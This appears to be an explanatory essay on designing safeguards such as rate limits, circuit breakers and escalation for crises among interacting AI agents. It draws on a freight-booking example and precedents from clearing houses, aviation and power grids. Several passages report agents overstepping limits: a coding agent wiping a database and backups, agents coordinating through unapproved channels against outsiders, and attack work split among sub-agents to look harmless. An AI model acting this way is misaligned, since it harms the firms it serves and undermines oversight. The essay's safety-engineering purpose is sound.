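# Designing safeguards in advance for crises between interacting AI agents

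## What an interaction crisis is, and why there is no record to learn from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly plans a step, carries it out through a tool such as a booking system, and reads the result before planning the next. Companies already run agents to write code and answer customers. Consumers run them too. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that these consumer agents have begun to turn up as "users" of companies' services. When one party's agent deals with another's, each responds to what the other does, and the outcome depends on both.

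An interaction crisis is a fast, serious failure that arises from how several agents respond to one another rather than from a fault in one agent alone. An agent's partner is another agent that it deals with and that someone else runs. The platform is the shared system through which they deal with each other, and on which someone can enforce common rules.

Engineers usually build safeguards from incident data, records of real failures like the ones the safeguards have to stop. Almost no such records exist for interaction crises. The alternative is to design the safeguards before the failures occur.

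### A freight-booking platform

In an invented example, hauliers offer lorry slots on a platform, and 1,000 buying agents from many developers book them for shippers. Each agent makes 6 bookings an hour at an average price of £500. Together they make 6,000 bookings an hour, or 100 a minute, worth £3m an hour. The platform has 3,000 slots on offer at any moment, so buyers normally book the equivalent of the whole stock every half hour, and hauliers replenish it at the same rate. If the five staff on duty tried to check every booking, each would have three seconds per booking.

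Now suppose a storm closes a motorway and slots look scarce. It is prudent for each agent to hold three slots for its next load and cancel two later. If all 1,000 agents do this once, they hold all 3,000 slots on offer, though only 1,000 loads need moving. An agent that looks a second later finds nothing available, and it may start to bid higher or grab any slot that a cancellation frees. Other agents then react to that. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a developer who had tested any one agent alone would have passed it.

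Ordinary software has already failed in this pattern. SiliconANGLE's *well behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) recounts a failure at Cloudflare, which carries a good deal of the web's traffic. A change of permissions made a query return duplicate results, the configuration system turned them into a valid but oversized file, and the program that handles traffic rejected it. Every component did what its designers had intended. Those components followed fixed rules, whereas AI agents choose their responses as they go, which makes such a chain harder to trace in advance.

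### Faults, attacks and crises

An interaction crisis is one that could not have arisen in essentially the same way with a single AI system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough survey of the field, uses this test to decide which risks to cover. An incident can be fast and damaging and still fail the test. *Inteligența artificială scapă de sub control în companii*, a Romanian press report in Adevărul, relays the account of a founder whose company makes software for car-rental firms. A coding agent tried a shortcut around an error and wiped the company's database and its backups in nine seconds. It would have done the same if no other agents had existed.

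An attack also differs from an interaction crisis because somebody intends the harm. An essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace-research institute, distinguishes malicious use, such as tricking an agent into handing over secrets, from accidental harm that agents cause through failed coordination or clashing goals. A defender can respond to an attack by finding the hostile party and shutting it out, which would not work in the freight example because no party is hostile.

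In practice the categories overlap, since a bug or an attack can start an interaction crisis. Reid and colleagues point out that the failure of a single agent can spread or grow when other agents respond to it. A rough test based on the definition is whether the trouble would end if the agent that started it were switched off. For example, a buying agent with a bug might book fifty slots a minute. If order returns when its operator stops it, the problem was a fault. If the other buyers have meanwhile begun to hoard and carry on hoarding, it has become an interaction crisis, and repairing the first agent will not end it.

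### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal and still fail to act together. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, two language models had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experimenters created the clash deliberately and the models (GPT-3.5) are now old, so the failure rate itself means little. The example is useful because each model was following a perfectly good rule. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become less common as agents get better at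 communicating, except where decisions take a split second or communication takes too many resources.

Conflict covers cases where agents with different but overlapping goals end up with one outcome when another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. For example, an AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The freight buyers' triple holds do the same thing on a larger scale. There is some experimental evidence that agents end up in this kind of conflict. In GovSim, a 2024 test that Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, and even the best model kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Models have improved a great deal since, but greater skill may not help because the problem lies in the incentives. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict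 and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable.

Agents collude when they cooperate although everyone else needs them to compete. German petrol stations widely adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017, and investigators later found that margins had risen by 28% where two stations shared a local market. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that agents which each pass their safety checks can drift into collusion, and that auditing one agent at a time cannot detect it. High petrol prices are harmful but hardly a crisis, and they last long enough for economists to collect data on them. The fast failures that safeguards must catch without such data come mostly from miscoordination and conflict.

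### Why trial and error fails here

Most software improves as people fix its small failures. This works when failures are frequent and do little damage, and when someone has time to examine them.

Interaction crises are rare, so a quiet period proves little. Suppose the freight platform has run for a year without one. If the chance of a crisis were *p* on every day, independently, the probability of a clean year would be (1 − *p*)^365, which drops below 5% only once *p* passes about 0.8%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a clean year cannot rule out a rate of nearly three crises a year. Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes the daily chance stays the same, but developers keep replacing the models behind their agents. Small trials also mislead. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation can run many copies of one agent, so that a single flaw produces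 the same failure in all of them at once. Ten copies on a test platform might do no visible damage where several hundred would empty the board.

A crisis can also be over, or beyond repair, before anyone can react, so people can learn from it only afterwards. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can cascade through a system faster than a human can intervene. On the freight platform, if staff need ten minutes to notice and understand a problem, 1,000 bookings worth £500,000 will have gone through at the ordinary pace, and agents in a scramble will book faster than that.

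By then some of the harm is permanent. The platform can cancel a booking, but it can't recall a lorry that has left with the wrong load, or undo the delay to hospital supplies that sat in a depot because speculative holds had taken up the space on the lorries. Even a reversible mistake between firms takes agreement to undo, since the other firm may already have resold the slot.

### The record at the end of 2026

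Incident data on AI agents do exist, and in some quantity. They are mostly about other things.

The most useful collection is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which contains 487 records drawn from public disclosures between 2022 and September 2026. Of these, 285 are weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, and only 5 of them involved real harm. Another 110 are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild. The remaining 92 are failures with no attacker, and 87 of those harmed somebody. An interaction crisis would most naturally belong with these 92, but the mechanisms listed for them are destructive commands, publishing without being told to and control failures in physical machines, all of which can happen with a single system. The registry also has a label for cascading failures, but it covers any fault that spreads across agents, sessions, workflows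 or a fleet, including faults inside one firm's own systems. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, note that public disclosures cannot yield a failure rate.

Other collections exclude interaction crises by design. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents, all between an agent and the people using or encountering it. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) draws on 150 production incidents in systems that combine several AI components, so it covers how the parts of a single system fit together.

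Some of the best-known incidents of the past year involved several agents. Anderson discusses three in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In two of them, agents coordinated through unapproved channels during security tests and acted against outsiders. In the third, human attackers ran an espionage campaign and split the work among sub-agents so that each piece looked harmless. In each case, the agents all ran on one developer's models, and the danger was that they worked together too well.

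Agent platforms have supplied more anecdotes than data. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports manipulative scams on Moltbook, a social network for agents, often directed by people. The closest thing to an interaction crisis occurred in a laboratory study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which Natalie Shapira and collaborators let agents interact for two weeks while testers simulated hostile behaviour. According to a press report reposted on SoylentNews, minor errors escalated into system failures, and some agents kept exchanging messages for at least nine days. The OECD's *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is based on research of this kind, not on an event outside the laboratory.

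None of these sources documents a crisis between the agents of independent firms. Neither does the November 2026 Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. In it, Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the loss-of-control events so far have been in cyberspace and that they "could easily occur in financial markets". Older automation offers precedents, especially the 2010 flash crash in American shares, but these involved trading algorithms, not general-purpose agents.

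The absence of reported crises is poor evidence of safety, mainly because companies still rarely connected agents to one another deliberately when Reid and colleagues consulted them in mid-2026. Incidents are also disclosed slowly and often without a full explanation. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 incidents kept by the company Manifold Security, in which the median delay before disclosure was 70 days and only 24% of cases came with a full root cause. At that pace, a crisis in mid-October 2026 would be disclosed in late December. A crisis between firms would be even harder to recognise, since each firm holds only its own logs and may find that its own agent behaved correctly.

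Nobody has yet built the systems needed to gather evidence about interaction crises. There is no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), and SIPRI's essay finds no framework that requires or enables laboratories to test their agents against other laboratories' agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of September 2026 proposes incident reporting together with automatic containment that works at the speed of the AI systems. The containment has to be built before the reports are available.

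### Five safeguards, in the order in which they act

On the freight platform the storm has closed the motorway and the holds are piling up. Five safeguards come into play, roughly in this order:

1. A rate limit is a cap on how many actions an agent or group of agents may take in a given time, and it is in force before anyone knows that something is wrong, so it slows the rush from the first minute.
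2. A safe default is the action an agent takes when it does not know what is going on, such as keeping the bookings it has and placing no new ones when the board is suddenly empty.
3. A fallback protocol is a sequence of steps, fixed beforehand, for dealing with a partner that behaves unexpectedly, for example a haulier's agent that withdraws a slot it has just confirmed.
4. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, say the share of slots that buyers hold but have not paid for; the moment at which it acts is the trip.
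5. Escalation hands a decision from an agent to a human, so that the duty staff can settle whose holds to release and when to reopen.

The order can vary. A well-designed agent may escalate a single odd booking long before any circuit breaker trips. But only escalation brings in fresh human judgement during the crisis, so people have to get the other four right beforehand.

Different parties also control these safeguards. A developer can build the safe default and the fallback protocol into its own agent without asking anybody. The circuit breaker belongs on the platform, because no buyer's agent has figures for all 3,000 slots, and the platform can impose it because every buyer has accepted its terms. The example is therefore in the middle of the three governance tiers that Reid and colleagues distinguish. Where agents meet on the open internet with no platform between them, a firm can count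 only on the safeguards it has built into its own agent.

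## Have safeguards designed in advance worked? Clearing houses, airliners and power grids

Other industries have also designed safeguards against fast failures that involve many parties, and some of those safeguards have since been tested in a real crisis. How much such a precedent can teach depends on what evidence its designers had. In a same-accident precedent, they had already seen the accident they wanted to prevent. In a related-accident precedent, they had seen similar accidents in a neighbouring field. In an analysis-only precedent, they had seen no comparable accident and relied on models and reasoning. People who design safeguards for agents have almost no incident data of their own, so they should take the least encouragement from same-accident successes.

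### Clearing houses: Lehman in 2008 and Nordic power in 2018

When two banks agree on a trade, a clearing house replaces their contract with two new ones, one between itself and each bank, so that neither bank loses money if the other fails. The clearing house takes on this risk instead. When a member goes bankrupt, the clearing house must still honour its contracts with the other side of all that member's trades, and get rid of the member's positions before prices move further.

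Each member of a clearing house deposits margin in advance, which is collateral that should cover the likely loss on its positions during the days it would take to dispose of them. The member pays in more as prices move against it. Finanstilsynet's *Nasdaq Clearing AB* (2018), a notice from Norway's financial regulator, explains that margin relates mainly to the risk in a member's whole portfolio. Members also contribute to a shared default fund. Surviving members lose money only if closing out a failed member costs more than the margin it had posted. The clearing house then usually covers the first part of the shortfall from its own capital and takes the rest from the default fund.

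The clearing house also tries to keep *C* low. It first hedges the failed member's portfolio by taking positions that gain value when the portfolio loses it. Then it auctions the hedged portfolio to the surviving members. A hedged portfolio is easier to sell because its value no longer changes much from day to day and nobody has to hurry. Since the procedure depends on traders at other firms, clearing houses rehearse it with them in exercises called fire drills.

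The London clearing house LCH.Clearnet had such a procedure for interest rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange fixed for floating interest payments. It launched its swap service, SwapClear, in 1999, according to LCH.Clearnet (2009), and no member defaulted until Lehman Brothers collapsed on Monday 15 September 2008. LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) puts Lehman's swap portfolio at 66,390 trades in five currencies. The $9 trillion is the notional value, on which the parties calculate interest, and the money at risk was far smaller.

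Member banks sat in rotation on LCH.Clearnet's default management group. After Lehman defaulted, the group sent experienced traders it had picked beforehand to work beside the clearing house's risk managers, according to the firm's own account, reproduced in DerivSource's *LCH.Clearnet’s SwapClear service manages first default in conjunction with OTCDerivNet*. They netted the positions down and then hedged them, as Sourbes describes in *CCPs confront the difficult maths of default management*. The members then bid for the portfolio at auction. The process was complete by 8 October, 23 days after the default. Lehman's own margin had covered the cost, and the default fund was intact.

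This is a good related-accident precedent. Clearing houses had closed out failed members on futures exchanges before, including Barings in 1995, but none had disposed of a huge book of swaps, which dealers trade privately and which can run for thirty years. LCH.Clearnet and its members had worked out how to do this without an earlier case to copy, and their method worked the first time they used it.

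This case supports only limited conclusions. It is a single event, and much of the evidence comes from the clearing house itself or from *The Lehman Case*, an account by CCP Global, the industry's own association, though press coverage was just as favourable. de Terán (2008) called the default the largest and most complicated that any clearing house had handled. Central banks were also supporting the banks that had to bid. LCH.Clearnet was then the only clearing house for these swaps, so it could use the best traders without competing for them with other clearing houses. After 2008 governments pushed far more derivatives into clearing, and Sourbes points out that in a similar default several clearing houses would now need help from the same banks at the same time.

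Ten years later Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish clearing house that handled Nordic power contracts, went through much the same procedure with a worse result. One of its members was Einar Aas, a private Norwegian trader who cleared his own trades. On 10 September 2018 the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices widened by 17 times its average move. Aas lost money as it widened and missed a margin call that day, and Nasdaq started default procedures early the next morning, according to *Deconstructing default* by FIA, the futures industry's trade association. Clarus' *Default at Nasdaq Clearing* reports that Nasdaq invited four firms to bid for his portfolio and that one of them took it over on 12 September.

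Nasdaq paid €7m of the €114m shortfall, and the other members' contributions covered the remaining €107m, out of total default resources of €166m. The members then had two business days to refill the fund or face default themselves, according to Buli (2021), in *Nasdaq Clearing fined $36 million in Sweden over 2018 trader default*. They had done so by 17 September. The last layer of protection held, but one trader's mistake used up more than two-thirds of it, and a second large default that week might have emptied it. The rule for refilling the fund also sent a sudden bill to energy firms that had nothing to do with Aas's bet. A safeguard for AI agents that passes a loss on to partners can also spread the crisis to them.

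The main problem was in Nasdaq's preparations, not its default procedure. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish regulator, noted at the time in *FI's comments on Nasdaq Clearing's decision today* that Nasdaq had followed its default framework. Its later investigation found that Nasdaq had calculated the margin wrongly and set its requirements for members' financial and operational capacity too low, as The Trade's *Nasdaq Clearing fined $36 million in Sweden for trader default* reports. In the formula, *M* was already too small before the default.

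*C* probably suffered as well. LCH.Clearnet hedged Lehman's portfolio, which gave it weeks to sell, and could offer it to large banks that traded swaps every day and had agreed in advance to take part. Nasdaq approached four firms and sold within about a day of the default.

The regulator fined Nasdaq 300 million kronor and issued a formal warning. By then the firm had taken steps to correct the deficiencies, according to PostTrade 360's *Nasdaq Clearing fined 300 million SEK after Aas default*. The IMF had judged the supervision of Sweden's clearing infrastructure appropriate and effective only a year before the default, so an outside review had not flagged the weakness either. Nasdaq's case is a precedent for safeguards against a familiar kind of accident, since by 2018 the industry had dealt with many defaults, including Lehman's. Nasdaq got the crucial number wrong even though it had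 far more experience to draw on than SwapClear's designers did in 1999.

### Airliners: rules tuned on simulated encounters

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a last resort for aircraft that have come too close despite air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and estimates the time left before they meet by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Two airliners 10 km apart and closing at 400 metres a second have 25 seconds. At around that point TCAS tells the crew to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Because TCAS coordinates machines that can belong to different operators, it is the closest of these precedents to two firms' agents dealing with each other.

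The collision-avoidance system on airliners is a same-accident precedent, because airliners had collided in mid-air before anyone designed it, most famously over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Those accidents showed engineers that they needed such a system, but not how it should behave. If it warns too early, crews get constant false alarms and learn to ignore them, and if it warns too late, they have no time to move. A handful of accidents was too little evidence for choosing between a warning time of 20 seconds and one of 30.

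Engineers tested the rules for avoiding mid-air collisions on simulated encounters. The American aviation regulator assigned surveillance to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1974 and the avoidance logic to the research company MITRE. The first commercial systems flew in 1990. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2009), in *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft*, regard simulation as a condition of deployment and stress that the simulated encounters must match how aircraft really move at close range.

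The method begins with radar recordings of aircraft that came near one another. Engineers fit a statistical model to the tracks, usually a Bayesian network, as Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* explains. Such a network stores linked probabilities, for example how likely a turn is at a given altitude and speed. The engineers draw a large number of artificial encounters from the model. For each one, a simulator moves the aircraft forward in time, applies a model of the imperfect sensors, checks whether the avoidance rules would issue a command, and follows the aircraft to see how close they get. The same encounters then run without the system. The result is a risk ratio:

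*R* = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

If a million simulated encounters produced 1,000 near collisions without the system and 100 with it, *R* would be 0.1.

The amount of radar data matters because rare manoeuvres cause much of the danger. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) trace the history of these models since the 1980s and list data sets of 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites, 2,387 from 6 sites and 427,367 from 134 sites. If pilots make an awkward manoeuvre in one encounter in a thousand, we would expect the smallest set to contain it once or twice and the largest more than 400 times. The models also became more detailed, from vertical motion only to three-dimensional paths with repeated changes of speed and direction.

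Nearly all the aircraft in those recordings passed each other safely. The engineers used a few accidents to identify the danger and a very large record of ordinary traffic to design the response. A platform for AI agents has no record of interaction crises, but it can log its ordinary traffic.

TCAS was tested gradually in airline service, where engineers monitored what it did. Their monitoring led to a series of changes and eventually to an international version, which became compulsory worldwide for larger passenger aircraft in January 2003. The main surprises came from how people responded to the system. The 2002 collision at Überlingen showed that the designers had not settled what should happen when TCAS and a controller gave contrary instructions. A later version reversed its instruction more readily when one aircraft did not comply. It also replaced a spoken command that some crews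 had misunderstood with the words "level off".

Safeguards designed in advance have a good record overall. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, cite evidence that TCAS substantially reduced the risk of mid-air collision. They also found its rules hard to modify because engineers had built up the logic piece by piece, so a change made for one type of encounter could affect others.

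Its successor, ACAS X, replaces hand-written rules with an optimisation. The designers specify what they want to avoid and how aircraft and pilots tend to behave, and a computer works out the best instruction for each situation. In a simplified form, the cost of giving instruction *a* in situation *s* is:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The situation *s* includes the vertical distance between the aircraft, their climb rates and the seconds left. The penalty *c* is very large for a near collision and small for disturbing the crew unnecessarily. P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next, and the sum is over all possible next situations. The minimum is over the instructions the system could give next. The computer starts from the moment of closest approach and works backwards until it has a cost for every combination of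 situation and instruction. In flight, the system gives the instruction with the lowest cost. The probabilities allow for pilots who fail to respond and for surveillance errors, as the fact sheet *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* explains.

An optimised rule is only as good as its designers' model of behaviour. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, list noisy sensors and variation among pilots as reasons such systems are difficult to build, even after decades of refinement. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that validation studies have relied heavily on large sets of fast simulations and have given limited coverage to sensor errors and variation among pilots. If this criticism holds in aviation, after fifty years of work on a single manoeuvre, it applies even more to a simulation of 1,000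 freight-booking agents whose developers change the models every few months.

### Power grids: load shedding in 2006 and 2025

All the generators in a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency is the same throughout the grid, normally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The frequency shows whether supply matches demand. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators make up the missing energy from the momentum of their rotating parts, which slows them down and lowers the frequency. Control systems then raise the output of the stations that have power to spare. If that isn't enough, the frequency keeps falling until generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

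Automatic load shedding interrupts this spiral by cutting off some customers. Relays in the local network measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of demand when it falls to preset levels. ERCOT's *Underfrequency Load Shedding* (2007) gives the settings for the Texas grid at the time. The relays cut 5% of the load at 59.3 Hz, another 10% at 58.9 Hz and a further 10% at 58.5 Hz. Suppose Texas suddenly lost generation equal to 12% of demand and had no reserves. The first cut would leave a gap of 7%, so the frequency would keep falling. The second would turn the gap into a surplus of 3%, and the frequency would recover with 85% of the load still supplied.

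North American utilities widely adopted load shedding after the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, in which surviving power stations could not carry the load and shut down one after another. Load shedding is therefore a precedent for adopting a safeguard after the kind of accident it is meant to prevent has already happened.

Its largest European test came on 4 November 2006. Staff at a German grid operator tried to relieve a heavily loaded line with a switching operation at a substation. They judged from experience, without running a simulation, that this would lower the current by 80 amperes. The current rose by 67 amperes instead, and the line tripped. Other lines followed across the continent until the grid had split into three islands. UCTE (2006), the association of continental grid operators at the time, called it the most severe disturbance in its history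 by the number of operators involved and the size of the frequency deviations.

The western island was short of power, and its frequency fell sharply. Load shedding and reserve generation restored normal frequency fairly quickly but cut off more than 15 million households. This was a success, because a collapse of the whole island would have cut off far more people for much longer. The north-eastern island had too much generation and too high a frequency, and the grid's automatic defences against a surplus were weaker than its well-practised ones against a shortage. Operators there had little control over many of the generating units, and wind farms that had disconnected came back on automatically, which made the surplus worse. Modern Power Systems describes the resulting over-frequency as long-lasting.

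Load shedding can also fail in the kind of emergency it was designed for. On 4 July 2025 a broken wire took out a high-voltage line in the Czech Republic. A couple of minutes later generation in the area dropped unexpectedly, the remaining lines overloaded, and part of the grid was cut off from the rest. According to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), published by UCTE's successor, ENTSO-E, demand in the isolated area exceeded generation by so much that load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed immediately.

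The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was a different kind of failure, involving voltage, which varies from place to place, unlike frequency. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, the part of the power flow that swings back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage. Spanish rules at the time required many wind and solar farms to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

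On that day this relationship produced a cascade, which Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reconstructs from the final report of ENTSO-E's expert panel. Rising voltage triggered overvoltage protection that disconnected some generators. Without their absorption, the voltage rose again and more generators disconnected. The grid lost 355 MW near Granada at 12:32:57, 727 MW near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW in several regions within the next two seconds. Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the loss near Granada.

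Load shedding activated as planned during the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal but did not prevent it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of slides for the press, attributes this failure to the "overvoltage nature" of the event. The relays responded to falling frequency, and the frequency fell seriously only when the cascade was well under way. Disconnecting customers does not lower the voltage. It may have raised it, because it reduces the load on the lines and, according to the slides, lightly loaded lines push voltage up. In the panel's simulations, more inertia, the rotating mass that slows a fall in frequency, would not have saved the system either.

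Several other safeguards failed at the same time. Half an hour earlier, operators in Spain and France had followed an agreed protocol that damped oscillations in the grid but raised voltages. Shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but staff had disconnected some of them only minutes before and had to reconnect them by hand. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and nobody had time to switch on the rest. Some generators' protection was set to disconnect them at lower voltages than the rules allowed. The official scale for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, but *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reprints part of the panel's report, notes that voltage exceeded 1.1 times its reference value for 16 seconds.

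Engineers had some warning of the Iberian blackout, although ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the first event of its kind, which is true of the full blackout. According to Power Magazine, the investigating panel found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe, and it began by amending two of the recommendations from that investigation. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) concludes that the conditions were challenging but should not have been unexpected. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, emphasised that generators had failed to provide the dynamic voltage control the rules required. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and the panel attributed the blackout to the regulations and the manual switching of the reactors as well as the generators.

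The panel's voluntary recommendations include automatic control of the reactors, dynamic voltage control by generators wherever possible, defence plans that respond to fast voltage changes, and regular joint drills. Iberia's defence plans belong with the same-accident precedents and show a weakness of that grade. Their designers knew a great deal about falling frequency and built the plans mainly for that, so the plans did little to help when voltage rose instead.

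### None of these designers started from nothing

On the evidence here, every one of these safeguards had incident data behind it. TCAS, load shedding and Nasdaq's default procedure followed accidents of the same type, and SwapClear's procedure drew on defaults in neighbouring markets. The cases also come from heavily regulated industries that publish long investigations, which is one reason they can be studied. They therefore don't prove that safeguards for agents will work if designers rely on analysis alone.

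But past accidents contributed less to these designs than the objection implies. They showed that a danger existed, but most of the settings came from recordings of safe flights, calculations of how fast a grid slows down after a given loss, and traders' knowledge of how to hedge a portfolio. Designers of agent safeguards can already identify the dangers from experiments and from related accidents, such as the flash crash of 2010, which led American regulators to strengthen the halts that stop trading when share prices fall too fast. So the designers of agent safeguards are best compared with those of SwapClear in 1999, who knew the general type of accident from other markets but had to work out the details for their own.

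The freight platform records 48,000 bookings in an eight-hour day, and its engineers could fit a model of normal buying to those records, as aviation engineers did with radar tracks. They would soon learn how many slots an agent usually holds and how quickly it cancels, but not what 1,000 agents do when the board is suddenly empty, because it has never been empty. Encounter models have the same limit, since they generate the types of manoeuvre that pilots have already made. This limit matters more for agents than for pilots, because agents may behave very differently in a scramble for slots than on a quiet afternoon.

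More incident data would not necessarily close the gap either. Nasdaq had plenty of data and still set its margin too low, and Iberia's defence plans were better suited to earlier blackouts than to the one that happened.

### Physics does not adapt, and agents do

The other serious objection is that grids and aircraft obey known physical laws, whereas agents change their behaviour in response to the safeguard. A falling grid frequency will still mean a shortage of power next year. Generators don't act in anticipation of load shedding, but a buying agent might try to get ahead of a booking freeze. If it had learned that the platform freezes new bookings once buyers hold 80% of the slots, it would have a reason to grab slots at 75%, and the threshold would bring on the rush.

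This difference limits what load shedding in particular can teach, but the other cases still apply. A clearing house deals entirely with parties who pursue their own interests and would exploit a weak rule. The Lehman procedure gave members a reason to help, since a disorderly sale would have cost them money they had contributed to the default fund. LCH.Clearnet did not need to predict what each bank would think, because it had arranged beforehand that a bank acting selfishly would still want the auction to succeed.

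Aviation safeguards also depend on human behavior, because pilots must carry out the instructions. The designers of ACAS X assigned a probability to pilots not responding and had a computer find instructions that work reasonably well even when some don't. Designers could do the same for a buying agent that ignores the platform's request to release its holds. The comparison is limited because pilots have common training and every reason to avoid a collision, while agents from many developers share neither training nor goals.

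The engineers in Iberia understood voltage well, but they lacked an accurate picture of how thousands of devices, with many different owners and settings, would act together. Grid operators could neither see nor control most rooftop solar systems, and data from two inverter manufacturers show that these systems tripped as the voltage rose. Germany had faced a similar problem with its 50.2 Hz rule, under which solar systems across the country would all have disconnected at the same frequency. In both cases each device followed a fixed rule that made sense for that device, much as each freight buyer does when it holds three slots. A modern grid is partly a population of automatic decision-makers, and the Iberian grid failed in roughly the way one would fear from interacting AI agents.

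The objection does matter for design, because a safeguard is more robust if it doesn't depend on predicting how agents will react to it. Margin is one example, since a deposit covers a loss whatever the trader's strategy. A cap on how many slots an agent may hold is similar, at least until its owner runs several agents. A threshold is weaker if agents can anticipate it and rush to act before it is reached, so its designers have to test it against agents that know about it.

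### Conditions that the successes share

Each successful safeguard responded to a quantity that reveals the danger whatever its cause. A grid's frequency falls whether a power station has failed or a line has tripped, and the time to closest approach between two aircraft shrinks whether a pilot or a controller has made the mistake. On the freight platform, the share of slots that buyers hold but have not paid for would rise in a scramble, whether a storm, a rumour or a bug had started it. That share would not reveal a bidding war over slots that agents do pay for. A safeguard that measures one quantity can miss a crisis that shows up in another, as happened in Iberia, so the platform would need to measure prices too.

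Agreements or rules already required the people and machines involved to act. SwapClear's members had agreed to lend traders and bid. Regulators made TCAS compulsory, and the Texas rules required a check before every summer peak that each utility had installed its share of the relays. Pilots who lose radio contact follow a published rule, so controllers know what to expect from them. In Spain, by contrast, many of the generators that disconnected too early had protection settings that did not meet the requirements, and nobody had corrected them. For the freight platform, this means writing the safeguards into the terms that buyers accept and checking that their agents comply.

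Speed also matters. Relays and TCAS units detect danger in seconds, without a committee. LCH.Clearnet could use human judgement because hedging had slowed the problem to a pace at which people could work. The Spanish reactors needed a human decision during a cascade that took less than half a minute. The platform's five duty staff would also have too little time to decide unless an automatic safeguard had first slowed the bookings.

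The response also has to be large enough. Lehman's margin was large enough, but Aas's margin and the Czech load shedding were too small. In the freight scramble, a rule that released a tenth of the holds would free 300 slots, which buyers would take within three minutes even at their normal pace. Designers can do this kind of calculation before a crisis.

Finally, the organisations whose safeguards worked kept checking and revising them. Engineers monitored TCAS in service and revised it several times, and some of the most important corrections concerned interactions that the original simulations had not captured. Corrections also have to come quickly enough. According to UKERC, the Spanish operator had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable generators, but was still waiting for regulatory approval to change the rules when the blackout happened.

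## Finding the dangers before anything has gone wrong

The designers of a platform for AI agents have almost no past accidents to learn from, but they can identify many of its dangers from the design. They go through the actions each participant can take and ask when each action would do harm.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding the dangers in a system before anything has gone wrong. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that lead to them. Second, they draw who controls what. Third, they work out when each control action would be unsafe. Fourth, they write scenarios that explain how those unsafe actions could come about. They can begin before anyone has built the system, with a drawing of one controller, one action and the thing it controls.

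### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. On the freight platform, urgent goods such as hospital supplies might arrive late, shippers or hauliers might lose money they cannot recover, and firms might stop trusting the platform and leave.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. It has to be something the designers can influence, so a storm that closes a motorway does not count. It also has to leave out the cause. "A buyer's agent has a bug" is a poor entry, because it steers the analysts towards bugs and away from everything else that could produce the same state. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than seven to ten hazards, since gaps are hard to spot in a long list. The freight platform's analysts might start with three:

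1. Buyers hold slots for which they have no loads while other loads wait.
2. A haulier's bookings change faster than it can move its lorries and drivers.
3. A load has no committed lorry although its shipper believes that the booking is in hand.

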